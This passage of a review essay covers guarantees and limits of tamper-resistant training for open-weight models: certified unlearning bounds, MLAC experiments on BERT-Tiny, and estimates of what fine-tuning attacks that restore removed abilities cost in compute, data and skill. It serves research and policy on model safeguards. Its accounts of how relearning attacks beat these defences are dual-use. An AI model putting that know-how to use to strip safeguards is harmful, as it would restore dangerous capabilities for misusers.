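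*Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026), by Rosati and several of the SpecDef researchers, has the same aim for open-weight models. Rosati and colleagues say that the interventions in this line of work keep a model's outputs the same, and that its guarantees about convergence hold "under specified attack assumptions". The guarantees therefore cover a stated family of attacks, not everything that someone with the weights could do. If the method raises curvature through the weight matrices, the cost law may well apply to it too.

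Such assumptions can leave out attacks that someone with the model's files might try. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds protective components to a language model, including a layer with a cubic function, to resist malicious fine-tuning, but it excludes attacks that delete, bypass or replace the protected part.

### Guarantees about nearby weights

A developer could try to guarantee that the ability stays absent from all the weights near the released ones, instead of counting updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind. The developer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the model and tests how well each performs the forgotten task. The theorem uses these scores to give an upper bound on how well the model can do the task after somebody shifts its weights by a total distance of at most η and adds the same kind of noise.

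For example, suppose 98.9% of the noisy copies score 30% or less. After any shift no longer than σ, a noisy copy will still have at least a 90% chance of scoring 30% or less. To get the same guarantee for shifts of up to 3σ, the developer would need 99.999% of the noisy copies to score that low before the shift.

A guarantee for noisy copies doesn't cover every exact set of weights within the guaranteed distance, and an attacker has no reason to add noise. The distances are also small. In their experiments on image classifiers, Zhang, Xia and colleagues used total shifts of 0.4 and 0.8, which were enough to restore much of what gradient ascent had unlearned. In a model with seven billion weights, changing each by only 0.00001 moves the model a distance of 0.84, and an adaptive optimiser can move it that far in its first step. Rescaling the queries and keys also moves a model far outside the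 guaranteed distance without changing its outputs.

### Parity with a retrained model

Certified unlearning offers a different kind of protection. It uses randomness to make the unlearned weights statistically hard to distinguish from those of a model retrained without the forget set. For every possible set W of weights,

P(unlearned weights in W) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained weights in W) + ζ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. The smaller ε and ζ are, the more alike the models must be.

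The formula limits the chance that a relearning attack succeeds quickly on the unlearned model. Let W be all the weights from which at least one attack in a family succeeds within T updates. If a retrained model's weights would be in W 5% of the time, and ε is 0.5 and ζ is 0.01, the chance that the unlearned model's weights are in W is at most 1.65 × 5% + 1%, or about 9%. The family can include attacks with any learning rate, rescaling or edit to the weights, because they all start from the same weights.

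With small ε and ζ, this nearly guarantees parity with a model never trained on the forget set, though that model may itself learn quickly. The guarantee also covers only the documents in the forget set, so the model may still learn the same subject from documents the developer missed. For deep networks, certified unlearning typically requires adding noise during fine-tuning on the retain set, and the noise experiments on image classifiers suggest that this can reduce accuracy.

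### What a proof would still have to show

The mutual-information result rules out guarantees based on missing information alone, and the cost law rules out lasting security from raised curvature. Neither proof relies on few-shot learning. Li and colleagues' claim is much broader. Proving it would require showing that, for every useful model, some practical attack restores the unsafe ability. A single model built to relearn in one step can't prove this, and neither can a method for undoing one family of defences.

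Proving that a model is resilient would also be hard, because the developer would have to limit how much progress any allowed attack could make at every point in training, not only at the released weights. Rosati and colleagues note that the features inside a network change as it learns, so a measurement taken at release may soon be out of date.

To protect against determined attackers, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest looking to traditional computer security, including hardware that verifies what is running on it and encryption that allows only certain computations. These measures would restrict the free access to the weights that premise 1 assumes.

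## What partial resilience costs an attacker

A developer who can't guarantee that relearning will be slow can still try to make it expensive. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) explicitly aims to raise the attacker's cost. The goal is a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but is no better a starting point for a harmful task than a network with random weights.

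### What pretraining saves the attacker

Henderson and colleagues measure how much an attacker gains by starting from the released model. For an attacker with only n examples, the gain is in accuracy:

gain(n) = best accuracy from the released weights − best accuracy from random weights

Both figures are measured with the same n examples and the same number of attempts to find good training settings. If 50 examples bring the released model to 80% and a random network to 65%, the gain is 15 points. For an ideal self-destructing model, the gain is zero or less.

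When examples are plentiful, even a random network may learn the task. A second measure therefore sets a target accuracy and counts how much computing the attacker saves by starting from the released model. If that model reaches the target in 100 steps and a random network needs 1,000, the attacker saves 900 steps. Both measures show how far a model falls short of perfect resilience in the "no head start" sense, but the researchers tested only the first.

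Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), was an early form of rehearsing the attack. After each simulated attack of K steps, the developer updates the original weights:

new θ = θ − η · ∇(L_wanted − average of L_harmful over the K steps)

Training lowers the loss on the wanted task and raises the simulated attacker's loss at each step. It also strengthens the attacker by tuning its learning rate and output layer. With only two possible answers, the highest loss comes from a model that is confidently wrong every time, and an attacker could swap its answers. The researchers therefore fitted the best linear correction to the outputs before measuring the loss on the harmful task.

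The researchers tried MLAC on BERT-Tiny with a set of professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise each person's profession but be unable to learn to recognise their gender. The original pronouns revealed gender so clearly that even a random network learned to recognise it with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so the researchers changed every pronoun to "they" or "their".

After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, the researchers attacked the model with up to 50 combinations of settings and chose among them using the test data, which favours the attacker. At every dataset size, the model learned to predict gender about as well as a randomly initialised network. An older method, which removes gender information without rehearsing any attack, made no visible difference. Rehearsing attacks of 16 steps was enough for MLAC to resist real attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

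The experiment was small. The attacks varied the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers were frozen. They did not rescale the weights, a technique that later sped up relearning in another BERT-Tiny model. The protected model learned professions from few examples better than ordinary BERT-Tiny, but MLAC had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues left open whether such a model can still learn other harmless tasks.

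### The parts of the cost

An attacker's total cost has roughly four parts:

total = examples + (number of runs × price of a run) + skilled labour + lost quality

The effort of gathering examples depends on the target. Ten were enough to make Tang and Khanna's unlearned models deceptive again, but an attacker restoring independent facts has to find every one of them. For some targets, the model can supply the examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests could generate the examples needed to undo that training.

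The price of a run grows with the size of the model and the amount of training text. An experienced attacker needs fewer runs to find a good learning rate. Software can replace some of this skill by searching through settings, and Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings per attack this way, but the attacker then pays for more runs.

*Lost quality* matters if the attack damages the model's other abilities. An attacker who wants only one kind of picture may not care that the model has forgotten landscapes. But help with a long technical project also requires general reasoning, so a defence that forces the attacker to damage that reasoning may more strongly deter someone who wants such help.

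### The computing bill

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to calculate the output and four to calculate the gradient. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained is a good test case. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, which makes at most 328 million tokens, and the researchers give the total as 305 million. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, this comes to

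6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

An Nvidia H100, a common high-end chip, would finish the run in just under nine hours if it sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the run would cost between $24 and $31.

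Real training is less efficient. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip, which implies roughly a quarter of the assumed speed. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives a list price of $3.62 an hour for one version of the H200, so the run would cost about $123 today. The table extends this estimate to larger attacks and compares them with training a model of the same size from scratch, which took five days on 128 processors.

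| Work on a model with 6.9 billion weights | Chip-hours | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, calculated | 9 | $24 |
| One attack, at the measured speed | 34 | $123 |
| One attack with 20 times the tokens | 680 | $2,500 |
| 40 full-length attacks with different settings | 1,360 | $4,900 |
| Training from scratch | 15,360 | $42,000 |

After this attack, the filtered models still had less knowledge than the unfiltered one, so the $123 did not buy full recovery. Even if resilience were perfect, an attacker could train a new model instead, so the computing cost for a model this small can't exceed about $42,000 (the last row).

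Larger models cost more to attack. By the same formula, running 305 million tokens through a model that uses a trillion weights per token would cost about $3,500 at the assumed speed and nearly four times as much at the measured one. Such a model also doesn't fit on a single chip. Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced attackers will have the computing power and expertise to tamper seriously with the largest open-weight models.

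Computing does not always get cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But even if prices doubled, a $250 bill would deter few attackers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) estimates that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That cost is close to the one calculated above, but an attack of 10,000 steps would take minutes only if the attacker spread it over many chips.

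### Twenty times as many tokens

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, suppression during pretraining made the largest model take about twenty times as long to relearn as filtering alone did. At the H100 speed and price assumed above, attacking the filtered model takes about 1.5 seconds and costs a tenth of a cent, while attacking the suppressed model takes 32 seconds and costs two and a half cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that both budgets are small in absolute terms.

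A twentyfold increase matters more when the original figure is higher. For the 6.9-billion-weight model, it would raise the cost to about $2,500 and the time on two H200s to two weeks. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a group with a serious purpose.

The extra text may be a bigger obstacle than the extra computing. The papers in WMDP's forget set average about 6,200 tokens each. At that length, the attack on the filtered medical model used the equivalent of 16 papers, and the attack on the suppressed one about 335. Anyone can download 335 medical papers from PubMed, but 335 good documents on a subject people keep secret may be very hard to find. Twenty times the text used in the larger attack would be nearly half a million papers. An attacker could instead train on the same papers repeatedly, which requires only more computing, but each pass would probably teach the model less than the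 one before.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect good data to be the main bottleneck. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and consult experts. At $20,000, the data would cost about 160 times as much as the training run.

The $200,000 is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. It also paid for thousands of test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, but dangerous information would be harder to obtain than the fairly harmless WMDP material. Casper and colleagues are less confident in their later paper, which has several of the same authors, and say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck the data would be.

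### Where a modest delay is enough

Partial resilience is most valuable against accidental relearning. Casper and colleagues report that people download gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more than three million times a month, and presumably few of them want to restore dangerous abilities. A defence that withstands harmless fine-tuning protects these users even if a determined attacker can break it. Researchers have also come closest to achieving this kind of resilience, with ResAlign for images and filtering for biology.

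Resistance to relearning from harmless data also blocks the cheapest attack, which is to restore an ability by training on ordinary text instead of specialist material. That attack worked on the model protected by circuit breaking. Without it, an attacker has to pay for specialist examples, which may be the largest part of the total cost.

Casual misusers may also give up. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't change a model's weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with published software. Professional teams can retrain and edit it more extensively, and the best-resourced attackers have expertise, data and computing comparable to a model developer's. A few days of failed runs could stop many people in the first two groups. This is plausible, but it depends on guesses about how hard these people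 would try.

Resilience is even more useful to a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the provider can see each job. If ten examples restore an ability, limiting job length won't help, since almost any legitimate job is longer than that. But if relearning takes thousands of steps on specialised papers, the provider can set a limit below that or examine long jobs before they finish. The limit would have to apply to a customer's combined jobs, or the customer could split the training across several jobs.

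Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, makes a similar case for its own fine-tuning service, Tinker. Customers can use their own data and loss functions, while the company can monitor use, maintain safeguards and withdraw access.

### One success can serve everyone

Once one attacker has retrained the model to recover the removed knowledge and published the result, everyone else can download it without needing examples, a training run or skill. If the attack costs $2,500 in computing and a thousand people use the published weights, that comes to $2.50 per user.

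People already share altered models on a large scale. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* counts about 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Casper and colleagues also cite reports that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Sites that host models could remove such copies, which would make them harder to find. But Casper and colleagues report that these sites struggle to identify models that break their rules. Some methods can infer from a model's weights which earlier model it descends from, but applying current methods to a whole site such as Hugging Face would mean comparing millions of pairs of models. Copies that people have already downloaded would remain in use anyway.

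Another reply is that not every successful attacker will want to publish. Many hobbyists dislike models that refuse requests, so they have a reason to share one that doesn't. Someone planning a biological attack has good reasons to keep quiet, and someone who has paid for rare data may not want to give the result away. The collections of altered models seem to fit this, since people made many of them to remove refusals. But this may be because few developers have released models with dangerous knowledge removed, so there has been little to restore.

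Publication therefore undermines partial resilience more when many people want the same forbidden output, such as explicit pictures, than when only a few people want a piece of rare knowledge.

### Switching to another model

An attacker can also avoid a defence by using a model that doesn't have it. The most that a defence can add to the attacker's cost is therefore

the smaller of: the cost of relearning, or the cost of using the best undefended model instead

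The second cost includes any loss of quality. If an undefended model is free and just as good, the defence adds nothing, even if relearning would cost a million dollars. Henderson and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in restrictions on access, which work only if every developer of an equally capable model adopts them.

For example, an attacker who wanted a model similar in size to the filtered biology models but with more knowledge of the subject could download Llama 3.1 8B, which scored far higher on WMDP without any fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues built their models for research, not to compete with Llama, but a commercial developer that filtered its data would face the same problem.

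Attackers in 2025 evidently had many undefended models to choose from. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of that year, along with several image and video models. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, published tests of harmful fine-tuning done before release. Other developers may have taken steps they didn't report.

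The best reply is that a defence matters most when no undefended model is as capable. If the most capable open-weight model resists relearning, an attacker must either do the work of retraining it or use a weaker model. This advantage may not last long, because another developer could release an equally capable undefended model a few months later. It would last longer if all the leading developers used such defences. Attackers could still use older models, which nobody can withdraw, but these would fall further behind on difficult tasks.

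Developers can also use substitution as an excuse to do nothing, since each release adds little to what is already available. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new model with existing ones for this reason, but warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

### Cheaper examples and cheaper skill

Better AI models could lower the costs that currently matter most. They can write training examples, find and sort documents, write the code for an attack and test different settings. Researchers already use AI for some of this work. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write the background paragraphs for their relearning attack, and Glarou and Jaggi used AI tools to help write the code for their experiments. An AI agent that can run a series of training jobs could replace much of the skilled labour in the estimate.

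A model can't supply facts it lacks, so an attacker who wants to restore rare details needs another model that knows them or documents that contain them. If the other model runs on a provider's servers, the provider may refuse the request or notice a suspicious pattern of use. This protection gets weaker as capable open-weight models spread, because their users can switch off such controls.

Generated text can also look more useful than it is. As a defence, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on biology texts that a language model had written to be wrong, but this often raised WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological terms and so better at guessing. An attacker who checked only the test score might wrongly conclude that cheap generated text had restored the knowledge.

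An attacker who has the right documents may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can read them in its prompt. But a model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at finding the right documents and judging which ones to trust. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of language models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, removing knowledge would still hinder an attacker who gives the model a search engine.

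### How advisers and developers weigh it

Casper and colleagues, who come from universities, companies and the UK AI Security Institute, write that attackers with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Defences "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous", and it isn't yet clear whether even this is possible.

They still recommend working on such defences as one layer of protection among several. They suggest, among other things, applying the defences for longer or during pretraining, and rehearsing a wider range of attacks. But they see little incentive for companies to do this, since the work is risky and any safeguard will provide only limited resistance.

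The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred independent experts, similarly describes tamper-resistant training as promising but so far hard to make robust, according to Tse and colleagues. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the report sorts safeguards into four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's ability to withstand harm. Resistance to relearning belongs to the training layer. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can avoid most of the deployment and monitoring controls.

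Tse and colleagues draw advice for developers from this in a framework they wrote for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They say a developer should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves on release. Because nobody knows how long the model's safeguards will last, they say the developer should also treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model that stays on the company's servers. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences available, but not sufficient by itself.

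For models of intermediate risk, they recommend limited or gradual release. Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security organisations tested the model first, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Thinking Machines also did not rely on resistance to fine-tuning when it released the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company assumed that users could remove the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it trained versions that complied and tested what they could do. These versions were no more capable on weapons and hacking tasks than existing open-weight models, so the company judged that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It regards the removal of dangerous knowledge through filtering or later training as an open research question, and expects to need a different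 approach to safety as its models get closer to the frontier.
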